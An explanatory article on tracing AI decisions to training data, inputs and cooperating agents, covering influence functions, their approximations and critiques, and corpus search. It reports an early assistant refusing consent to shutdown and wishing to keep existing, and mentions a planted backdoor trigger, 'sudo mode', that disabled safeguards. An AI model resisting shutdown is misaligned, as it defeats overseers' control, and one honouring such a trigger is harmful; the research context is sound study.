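# Tracing AI decisions to their training data, their inputs and the agents involved

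## What it means to trace a decision

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), attribution means assigning an outcome, wholly or in shares, to the things that contributed to it. The outcome may be a false answer, a biased score or a refused loan. The contributors may be training documents, parts of the input, components inside the model, or one of several AI programs that worked on the same task. Research on training documents grew quickly after 2017, when Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied influence functions, a tool from statistics, to neural networks. Research on failures among cooperating programs is newer. Qi, Ma and colleagues reviewed it in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) and found no earlier systematic survey of it.

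### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge collection of text through the model and, at each point, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For example, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Each passage changes parameters that millions of other passages also change, so nobody can look up where an answer came from in the finished model.

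Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, or a bank's old case files. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says that pretraining supplies general knowledge and fine-tuning fits the model to particular tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more probable. An investigator may then find no document responsible for a decision, because the model learned from the scores.

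Once training ends, the parameters normally stay fixed. A user supplies an input, which may include instructions, a question and attached files. The program picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. This choice usually involves chance, so the same input can give different outputs on different runs, which makes it harder to test an explanation by running the model again.

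### A loan refused by three agents

An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools or messages, to complete a task. It might open a file, query a database, read the result and then choose its next step. Several agents that pass work or messages to one another form a multi-agent system, which is called a pipeline if they work in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues note that in a fixed sequence, early mistakes constrain every later step.

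Suppose a bank uses three agents to process loan applications. Agent 1 extracts the applicant's income from her documents. Agent 2 uses that figure and the rest of the file to score the risk that she will not repay. Agent 3 checks the file and writes the letter. One applicant sends in a payslip for €1,950. Her employer pays her every two weeks, so she earns about €4,225 a month and could comfortably afford the loan. Agent 1 records "monthly income: €1,950". Agent 2 scores her as a high risk. Agent 3 could compare the figure with the payslip but doesn't, and it writes that her income is too low for the repayments.

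Somebody who wants to know why the bank refused her could be asking any of four things:

- Which training data shaped the model? Perhaps nearly all the payslips in agent 1's fine-tuning examples covered a full month.
- Which inputs drove this decision? Agent 2 received an income, an employment history and a postcode, and any of them may have moved the score.
- How did the model compute the result? Agent 2 may have set the instalment against the income, or it may have reacted to some phrase that often accompanied refusals in old files.
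- Which agent's error mattered? Agent 1 mislabelled the figure and agent 3 let it through.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats attribution to training data, inputs and internal components as one mathematical problem. A function scores each candidate contributor to a given output, and only the choice of candidates differs. Failure attribution, the search for the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, has a similar mathematical form. In Qi and colleagues' formula, a function takes the system's configuration, the user's request and the record of the run, and returns one agent and one step.

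Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, even though they share a form. An auditor who asks only about agent 2's inputs will correctly learn that the income figure drove the score, but will have no reason to suspect that the figure is false. Agent 2 may have worked exactly as its designers intended.

Each of these inquiries needs records, and three kinds matter here. A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically while it operates, for example that agent 1 opened the payslip at 14:02 and agent 2 returned a score at 14:03. European law requires logs from certain AI systems. A transcript is the ordered record of what the agents wrote and did in one run; Qi and colleagues call it a trajectory. Provenance is the recorded origin and handling of a piece of data or an output. For the €1,950, it would include that the number came from the payslip, that agent 1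 labelled it "monthly" and that agent 2 received it with that label. A bank can keep a complete log of times and file names and still be unable to find the error if the log doesn't include the word "monthly".

### Resemblance, cause and responsibility

Suppose an investigator searches the pretraining text and finds, on an old consumer-advice page, a refusal letter that matches agent 3's almost word for word. The page resembles the output, but if the developer deleted it and trained the model again, the applicant would still be refused, probably in much the same words, since the web holds thousands of similar letters. A search for similar text would also miss the examples that taught agent 1 to treat every payslip as monthly, because they look nothing like a refusal letter.

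Saying that something caused an output means that the output would have been different without it. The direct way to establish this is a counterfactual test: change or remove one thing, run the system again and see whether the outcome changes. For example, if the bank approves the loan when we replace €1,950 with €4,225 and rerun agents 2 and 3, the wrong figure was a cause of the refusal.

Chang and colleagues measured how much the training text that resembles a model's answer differs from the text that causes it. For each of 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking for the country of a named college, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in two ways. They used BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, and their own method, TrackStar, which estimates influence, meaning how much the model's output would change if a training example had slightly more or less weight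 in training. BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact. Its top ten included such a sentence for 77% of prompts, compared with 50% for TrackStar. They then trained the model for one extra step on each retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. BM25's sentences raised it by 0.41% on average, and TrackStar's by 0.90%. Even the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

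The test somewhat favours influence methods, because the effect of a single training step is close to what they estimate. The model also dates from 2024. Chang and colleagues found that as models grew and trained for longer, the sentences TrackStar ranked highest more often stated the fact. Still, the sentence a person would pick as the source of an answer is not necessarily the one that affects the model most.

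Identifying the cause of a decision is difficult because there are usually several. Correcting agent 1's figure would have reversed the refusal, and so would a proper check by agent 3. Researchers commonly look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Here, that is agent 1's error. This convention is sensible for repairing software, but it means choosing one of several true causes. Qi and colleagues criticise most existing methods for assuming one cause and one effect when real failures have several of each.

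Responsibility is the question of who must answer for the outcome. Engineers blur this when they use "responsible agent" to mean the agent whose step caused the failure. Agent 1 caused this refusal, but it cannot apologise, pay compensation or reopen the file, as the bank can. The firm that sold the bank its document reader may also owe something if it promised that the product handled fortnightly pay, or a manager may have known of the problem and gone ahead. Rerunning the pipeline cannot settle who is responsible, because that depends on law, contracts and what people knew, and the causal finding is only one piece of the evidence.

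### Three ways to check an attribution

A list of "most influential documents", or the naming of an agent as responsible, is a hypothesis about what caused a decision. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) warn that acting on a wrong one can lead to unfair compensation, "unwarranted blame" and the deletion of harmless data. Researchers check these hypotheses by removing the supposed cause, planting a known one, or asking people.

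#### Removing the supposed cause

Inputs and agents are often easy to remove. Rerunning agents 2 and 3 with a corrected figure takes seconds, and repeating the run a few dozen times separates the effect of the correction from random variation. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) takes a similar counterfactual approach to measure whether an answer depended on a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer, as when agent 2 relies on agent 1.

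Removing training data means training the model again, and the number of training runs grows fast. *LoRIF* (2026) tested the effect of leaving out 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024 text sequences, using GPT2-small, a tiny model by current standards. Because training starts from random numbers, the experiment repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The repetition is necessary because, as Deng and colleagues point out, a model trained on a large modern dataset without one example is often indistinguishable from the original.

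One substitute that takes less computation is training tens or hundreds of models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the attribution scores predict how those models behave. This assumes that the effects of single examples simply add up. The extra training step that Chang and colleagues used takes even less computation, but it measures the effect of training a model on a text once more, which differs from the effect of never having trained on it.

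Removing a whole group of examples gives a stronger signal but can still mislead. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the text reasonably supported. For the facts the model had learned, they deleted the sentences that mention both parts of the fact (such as Warsaw and Poland) and many that mention only one, then trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The second model lost 261 facts but gained others, partly because deleting a name removed a wrong answer that had competed with the right one. The first model had learned about 660 facts, so the second still got about 400 of them right without the deleted sentences. Other text may have supported those 400 facts, the model may have guessed well from general patterns, or the filter may have missed some sentences, a gap that Sindlinger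 and colleagues concede.

The same procedure gave a far clearer answer for grammar. Words like "anymore" normally need a negation. Removing sentences that contain such words from a different corpus lowered the largest model's accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. All the experiments together took 1,730 GPU hours and used models with a 2019 design.

Removal therefore misses any cause when another would have led to the same decision. If the applicant's file had also lacked a proof of address, and the bank refused every such file, correcting her income would have changed nothing. The rerun would not have identified the false income figure as a cause, even though it was enough on its own to get her refused.

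#### Planting a known cause

Researchers can test a tracing method by planting the cause of a model's behavior and checking whether the method finds it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns the same made-up value. No earlier text could have taught the model these facts, so the researchers knew which documents had. TRAK, an established influence method, recovered about 90% of the right documents when a single document taught each function, but under 10% when 50 did. Adding decoy documents, which were worded like the test question but described a different function, cut recovery to nearly zero. These results are damaging because repetition and near-duplicates are common in real training text.

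Plain word matching did well throughout, but this reflects a weakness of planted tests. The invented function names occur in few other documents, so a search for these rare strings can find the planted documents without measuring cause. *DATE-LM* (2025) guards against this by combining planting with removal. It corrupts training text, for example by changing Italy to Canada, removes the ten examples that each method ranks highest, and retrains the model to see whether the false answer becomes rarer. Influence-type methods beat the simpler baselines on this test.

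Planting takes a moderate amount of work, because it requires some ingenuity and a round of fine-tuning for each variant. It takes less work in a pipeline, where the bank could falsify agent 1's figure in a hundred error-free files and count how often a tracing method names agent 1. Qi and colleagues list one collection of failed runs with planted errors that has more than 2,000 cases, while the hand-labelled collections in their comparison have between 148 and 307. They also caution that manufactured errors may not look like the ones that arise naturally. For example, a randomly falsified figure is easier to spot than a fortnightly wage with a plausible label.

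#### Comparing with human annotation

People can read a transcript and mark the agent and the step that went wrong, or read a passage and mark whether it supports an answer. This takes hours of skilled work, so the hand-labelled collections are small, and annotators disagree about failed runs. A more fundamental limit is that annotators record what looks like a cause to a careful reader. Their judgments may be good enough for the loan file, where the mislabelled figure is on the page, but they can be badly wrong for training data.

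In the Wikipedia experiment, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences that one influence method ranked highest for each fact. They found that 66% of these sentences mentioned only one half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. An annotator would mark most of the 66% as mistakes, and some probably are. Others may have affected the model exactly as the method estimated, by making "Paris" a more likely word in general. An annotator can't tell the two groups apart by reading the sentences, however carefully.

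For free-form writing, an annotator may have no training example to mark. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that a generated passage can mix facts, style and composition that correspond to no single training example. The paper used the extra-training-step test instead of annotation, and checked that test against full retraining for four passages.

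## Tracing an answer to training documents with influence functions

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a training example affected a model, without training the model again. Frank Hampel described the idea for statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang later applied it to neural networks, but the calculation took so much computing that researchers used it only on small ones. By 2022 the largest was an image model with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The work came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the University of Toronto.

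One of the outputs studied with influence functions came from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. A user told it that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It answered that it did not and would prefer to go on existing and learning. The model might have copied this from a single story or drawn on thousands of texts about machines and death. A list of the training sequences that most influenced the answer would be evidence for one or the other.

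### Deriving the formula

Let z₁ to z_N be the training examples and θ the list of all the model's parameters. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts example z: the higher the probability it gives to that text, the lower the loss. Training looks for the parameters θ* that make the average loss J as small as possible, where

J(θ) = (1/N) · [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

Now give one example z an extra weight ε. The best parameters, θ*(ε), are the ones that minimise

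J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

If ε is 0, nothing changes. Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing z.

The gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which a quantity rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum every slope is zero, so

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, which means that the left-hand side does not change as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

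H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. For every pair of parameters, it gives the rate at which the slope along one changes as the other moves. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ rescales the example's gradient. It shrinks the gradient in directions where J curves steeply, because a small parameter change there makes the predictions for other examples much worse, and enlarges it in directions where J is flat.

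Finally, let f(θ) be the output under investigation, such as the logarithm of the probability of the shutdown answer. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

The ᵀ means we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a single number. Multiplying that number by ε gives the predicted change in f. The formula has a minus sign because ∇L points towards worse predictions of z, and training moves the other way. A positive influence therefore means training on z makes the answer more probable.

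As an example of the formula, suppose the data are 2, 4 and 6, the model is a single parameter θ, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The average loss is smallest at the mean, so θ* = 4. To estimate the effect of removing the 6, we use the gradient of its loss, 4 − 6 = −2. The Hessian is 1, because the second derivative of half a squared error is 1. The output is θ itself, so ∇f = 1. The influence is −1 × 1 × (−2) = 2, and multiplying by ε = −1/3 predicts a change of −0.67, to 3.33. The true value is 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

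The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with the 6 still in the data. Taking the 6 out removes a third of that curvature, so θ moves further than the formula predicts. Dividing 0.67 by the remaining curvature of 2/3 gives 1, the true change. With N numbers instead of three, the estimate is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so for a thousand numbers it is only 0.1% too small. A language model learns from many millions of sequences, so this error hardly matters there, though other errors do.

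### Replacing the Hessian

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. No computer can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it. Earlier researchers used a procedure called LiSSA, which iteratively approximates the product of H⁻¹ and one gradient without constructing H. It often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every new answer.

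The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters. Developers of language models stop well before that, and a large network usually has many equally good settings, in which case H has no inverse. Several groups had already found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which Juhan Bae and others had proposed in 2022. It describes how the finished model changes when we adjust it to fit z better, with penalties for changing its parameters and its outputs on the rest of the training data. This function is well defined even if training stopped early, but it no longer describes the model that would have existed without z.

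In the formula, G + λI takes the place of H. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of H that treats the model's outputs as changing in a straight line when the parameters change. The damping constant λ, added along the diagonal, guarantees an inverse. G is as big as H, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), in three steps:

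1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, which splits G into one block per layer.
2. Build each block from two small tables, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs do. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block has 16 trillion entries. The two small tables have 17 million between them, and their inverses give the inverse of the block.
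3. Use the small tables to choose a set of directions in the space of parameters, then measure how much real gradients vary along each direction and put those measurements in place of the cruder values from step 2.

To apply the inverse, the program expresses a gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by its measured value plus λ, and converts the result back. It prepares the tables once per model and reuses them for every answer.

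Grosse and colleagues applied this only to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and left out attention, which passes information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared estimates with and without attention on a model with about 1.6 million parameters. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523.

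To check EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues compared its estimates with the proximal Bregman response on several small networks and on five answers from the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC matched the response about as closely as LiSSA did, in far less time, and both matched it better than a plain dot product of gradients, which is the formula without the Hessian. They did not retrain a language model without the documents they had identified. Retraining would have taken too much computation, and they did not expect a close match anyway, because EK-FAC estimates the proximal Bregman response rather than the effect of retraining.

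### Narrowing down the candidates

Even if the inverse is quick to compute, the formula requires the gradient of every candidate document. Computing these gradients for the whole training corpus would cost as much as pretraining the model, which Grosse and colleagues estimate at millions of dollars. A naive search would repeat that computation for every answer.

The researchers first tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, using a variant of the BM25 formula. This is fast, but it misses relevant documents that are worded differently. The alternative, query batching, compresses the gradient of each answer so that hundreds fit in memory, then computes the gradient of each training sequence once and compares it with all of them. For most of their results, they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens this way, or about 5 billion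 tokens. This was a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some documents with more influence than the ones they found.

### Model size, abstraction and word order

For the shutdown answer, the top sequences for the smallest model mostly shared a phrase with it. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and had no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the ship's computer, Hal, asks why the crew must leave it behind. The next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. Both are about wanting to survive, though neither shares much wording with the answer.

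The same shift appeared in other examples. For an arithmetic word problem about a girl selling clips, the most influential training sequence for the smallest model came from a text about a lawsuit over the clips that held up a lift, while one of the top sequences for the largest model was a worked problem about averages. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the English sequences that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but progressively more in larger models.

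Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) concluded that the models did not appear to be reciting individual training examples in their ordinary answers. An influence of 1 means that an extra copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. Across eight answers plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the answer. The method can detect copying, since for six famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the top sequences always contained the exact words. Tracing a typical answer, however, would produce a very long list of documents with small shares of the influence.

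Word order mattered more than they expected. They invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various sentences would influence the model's completion of it. Sentences that mentioned the presidency before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the mention of the presidency made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Translation showed the same pattern. Reversing a text so that the Mandarin preceded the English cut its influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation from 0.116 to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 of the Mandarin text by itself.

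They attributed this to how a network represents words it has already read in its lower layers and forms its predictions in the upper ones. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent the name when the model reads it, but does little to help the upper layers produce it. They cautioned that the finding is about influence estimates, which describe small changes around the finished model, and that real training may connect the two orders in ways the estimates miss.

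These lists look convincing, partly because Grosse and colleagues filtered them. They left out most sequences whose influence was concentrated on a handful of tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, but they didn't know whether such sequences were errors or real effects. They also analysed smaller models that had only been pretrained, while the assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned model. At best, the lists show why a smaller model might have been able to give such an answer. Anthropic named fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, as the next thing to study.

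### The linear datamodeling score

Comparing EK-FAC with the proximal Bregman response tests whether the approximation is good, but not whether removing the top documents would change the answer. To test that, researchers retrain models on random subsets of the data and summarise the result as the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

For each subset, the tester adds up the method's predicted effects for the removed examples and measures how much the retrained model's loss on a given answer actually changed. The score is the correlation between the subsets' ranking by predicted change and their ranking by actual change, usually averaged over several answers. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they agree no better than chance.

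For example, suppose a method predicts that removing four subsets will raise the loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the retrained models show rises of 0.02, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.09. The method puts one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, so it scores 0.8, even though every prediction is at least four times too large. The score therefore measures how well a method ranks data by importance, not how accurately it predicts the size of the effect. Computing the score for a 52-billion-parameter model would also require another pretraining run for each subset.

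### The case against influence functions

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the method with less compute and found that it mostly failed. They published the work in the peer-reviewed *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2025. In the 2024 preprint, they fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and Mistral, on small datasets of labelled examples. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set.

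They then assumed that the training examples with the same label as an answer were responsible for it. If the model gave a harmful answer, the top-ranked example should be one of the 20 harmful ones in the data. In other tests, they counted examples as responsible if they were of the same kind (the same emotion, grammatical transformation or type of sum) or had the same planted trigger, such as "sudo mode", a phrase that switched off the model's safeguards. They tried three versions of the influence formula: LiSSA, a faster method called DataInf, and the dot product without the Hessian. They compared these with RepSim, which measures how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are.

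| Test on Llama-2 | Top match correct, three influence methods | Top match correct, RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same grammatical transformation | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of sum | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Same trigger, one trigger in the data | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
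| Same trigger, five triggers in the data | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

RepSim does worse at finding all the harmful examples than at finding one. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, its top 20 matches included about half of them on Llama-2 and 16% on Mistral. The influence methods found 10% to 14%.

Li and colleagues gave three reasons for the failures, one of which is a mathematical argument about damping. A model fine-tuned with LoRA has substantial curvature in only a few directions, so once the damping term λ is added, the inverse is close to a constant times the identity matrix, and multiplying by it barely changes the ranking. LiSSA should then give nearly the same results as the plain dot product, as they observed. In pretrained models, however, Grosse and colleagues had found that including the curvature clearly helped. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's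 average curvature. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so their result may reflect LoRA and the methods they chose more than influence functions in general.

They also found that the accuracy of the influence methods rose and fell during fine-tuning. The derivation requires the model to have converged, but there was no clear point at which it had. This is a serious problem for any method that uses only the final parameters.

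The reason they considered most fundamental, that changes in parameters are a poor guide to changes in behaviour, is the weakest, because it overlooks the direction of the change. They found that fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13, and that fine-tuning it on harmful ones moved them by the same distance. The first model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests and the second with 90.95%. But two moves of equal length can affect an answer in opposite ways, and the influence formula accounts for this by multiplying the parameter change by the gradient of the output.

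The labels are open to dispute too. For an answer with step-by-step instructions for insider trading, DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper highest. Both texts are numbered lists of practical steps, so the harmless example may well have made much of the answer's wording more probable. The harmful examples are certainly why the model complied at all, but only removing them could show whether they did the most to raise the probability of these particular words. Li and colleagues ran one test of this sort, fine-tuning fresh models on only the examples that each method had selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, RepSim's selections produced better models, which is stronger evidence against the influence methods than the labels are.

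However, RepSim performed poorly throughout Yu and colleagues' tests with invented functions. Comparing representations seems to work well for finding texts of the same type, which most of the tasks in the table test, but poorly for finding the one text that taught a particular fact.

### Attempts to repair the method

Several newer methods each address one of these weaknesses. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse. They replace the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution over nearby parameter values, in which values with a lower loss are more probable, and average the output over it. Giving a training example extra weight shifts the distribution and so changes the average output. They estimate that change by sampling parameter values and measuring how the output and the example's loss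 vary together. In their ICLR presentation, they said the method currently worked with up to 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters, and that choosing the procedure's settings remained an open problem.

MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced in 2025, does not need a converged model. It works backwards through every training update to calculate how a small change in an example's weight would have affected the final model. The resulting derivative is exact for that training run, but it can still predict the effect of removing the example poorly, because removal is a larger change than the derivative describes.

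In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable those derivatives are. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic, then scored blocks of 512 tokens by their effect on unseen arithmetic problems. Over a full training run of the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and after 30,518 steps 44.7% of the scores were no longer finite numbers. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. With 12 retrained subsets per run, neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance.

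The method worked very well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained the larger model for 100 steps from each of four points in its training and attributed only those steps. When they retrained from the same points without various subsets of the data, the median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four cases and at least 0.99 in three. A dot product of gradients from a single point scored near zero. Over a longer stretch of 400 steps in the smaller model, the method's score fell to −0.08, although those runs also used smaller batches, so the number of steps may not be the only cause.

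They also repeated the analysis on the same blocks with a different random seed, batch size or training algorithm. The rankings of individual blocks were almost uncorrelated across runs, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. So a correct answer about which text mattered most in one training run may be wrong for another run on the same data. Results for whole types of text were more stable. Across runs, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks at more than twice their share of the data. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random.

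Yu and colleagues traced another failure to the loss function. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in that token. A token that the model predicts with 99% probability contributes a hundredth of the gradient that it would under the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The tokens that state a fact are often the ones the model has learned best, so they contribute very little to the gradient under the usual loss, and averaging over the document dilutes their contribution further.

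They fixed this by computing the gradients from the log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per invented function, plus decoys, the plain dot product recovered 1% of the right documents. Changing the loss to the log-odds raised this to 35%, keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. EK-FAC alone was not enough either. Without decoys, its recovery rate fell from 70% to 45% as the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50. On a separate collection of real facts, the new loss also improved retraining test results for all three methods tested, by up to 4.9 times.

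*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reverses the calculation. The method trains one copy of the finished model for ten steps towards the answer and another for ten steps away from it, then ranks the training documents by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This assumes that if learning the answer changes how well the model predicts a document, learning the document also changed how well it predicts the answer. The advantage is that the method needs only the training documents' losses, not their gradients. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, a document that made the answer less likely can rank first.

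For passages in the style of particular novelists, one extra training step on the top 20 documents changed the probability of the passage by 471% on average, compared with 104% for documents chosen with BM25. For factual text, the difference was much smaller (77% compared with 68%). In the retraining check, which used a corpus of only 2 million tokens, removing 20 to 100 of the top documents raised the loss on the passages more than removing the same number chosen by other methods.

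### How large a model retraining has confirmed

Retraining can also show whether an influence ranking is useful for changing a model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the source of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

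Scoring whole documents caused much of the trouble, because high scores often came from common function words or from a stray token in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the influence on non-toxic answers and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up about 2% of all tokens. Penalising those tokens during pretraining cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models with up to 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the scores contained real information. It is weaker evidence about where the toxicity came from, because penalising tokens teaches the model to avoid them, whereas removing them only stops teaching the model to produce them. Matlin and colleagues point out more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one does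 not carry over to another.

The 152-million-parameter model studied by Lee and colleagues appears to be among the largest for which researchers have passed the stricter test of correctly predicting what happens when training data are removed. Its full training run covered 3 billion tokens, but the confirmed predictions apply only to stretches of 100 steps. An attempt to cover an entire run failed on a model about half the size. The largest model that Grosse and colleagues analysed has over 300 times as many parameters, and nobody has retrained it to test whether the training text about Hal contributed to its answer about being shut down.

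## Finding the training text that an answer resembles

Estimating influence takes so much computation that Grosse and colleagues scanned only about 5 billion tokens for most of their results. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds. It can do this because it only looks for passages of the answer that also occur word for word in the training data, without estimating their effect. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe it as the first system to do this in real time for a full corpus of that size. The institute publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. The data for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, contain 3.2 billion documents. More than 99% of the tokens come from pretraining, and the rest from later stages such as fine-tuning.

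### How the search works

Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the developers sort it in advance. Their index, a suffix array, treats every position in the corpus as the start of a text that runs on to the end, and puts these texts in alphabetical order. If the corpus were only "the cat saw the dog", the sorted list would be:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
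4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

Suppose an answer contains "the dog ran away". The list has no such entry, but the phrase would belong just after entry 5. One of the entries next to that place always shares the longest possible opening with the phrase, so a single lookup finds the longest match, "the dog". Each step of a lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so searching trillions of tokens takes only about 40 steps.

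OLMoTrace processes an answer as follows:

1. From each token of the answer, it finds the longest span that also occurs in the corpus. Spans may not cross the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the program drops any span that lies inside a longer one.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which tend to be long and to contain rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length, or 23 spans for an answer of 458 tokens.
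3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the answer together as the search query, and colours them by relevance.

Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which need the most computation, on 98 conversations. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the search took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics processors.

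They also rated how closely the documents matched the topic of the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ratings didn't measure whether a document affected the answer. With early settings, a human expert gave the top document 1.90 on average and the top five 1.43. GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with the expert, gave 1.73 and 1.28. The researchers then used GPT-4o's scores to adjust the settings, which raised its averages to 1.82 and 1.50. With the new settings, it rated 63.3% of the top documents as relevant, meaning a score of 2 or 3. The rest were about something else or too general, even though the researchers had apparently tuned the settings on the same conversations.

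### What a match proves

In one example from the paper, OLMo writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace highlights the phrase and lists documents that contain it. The user can open one to read the surrounding text and find the address of the web page it came from.

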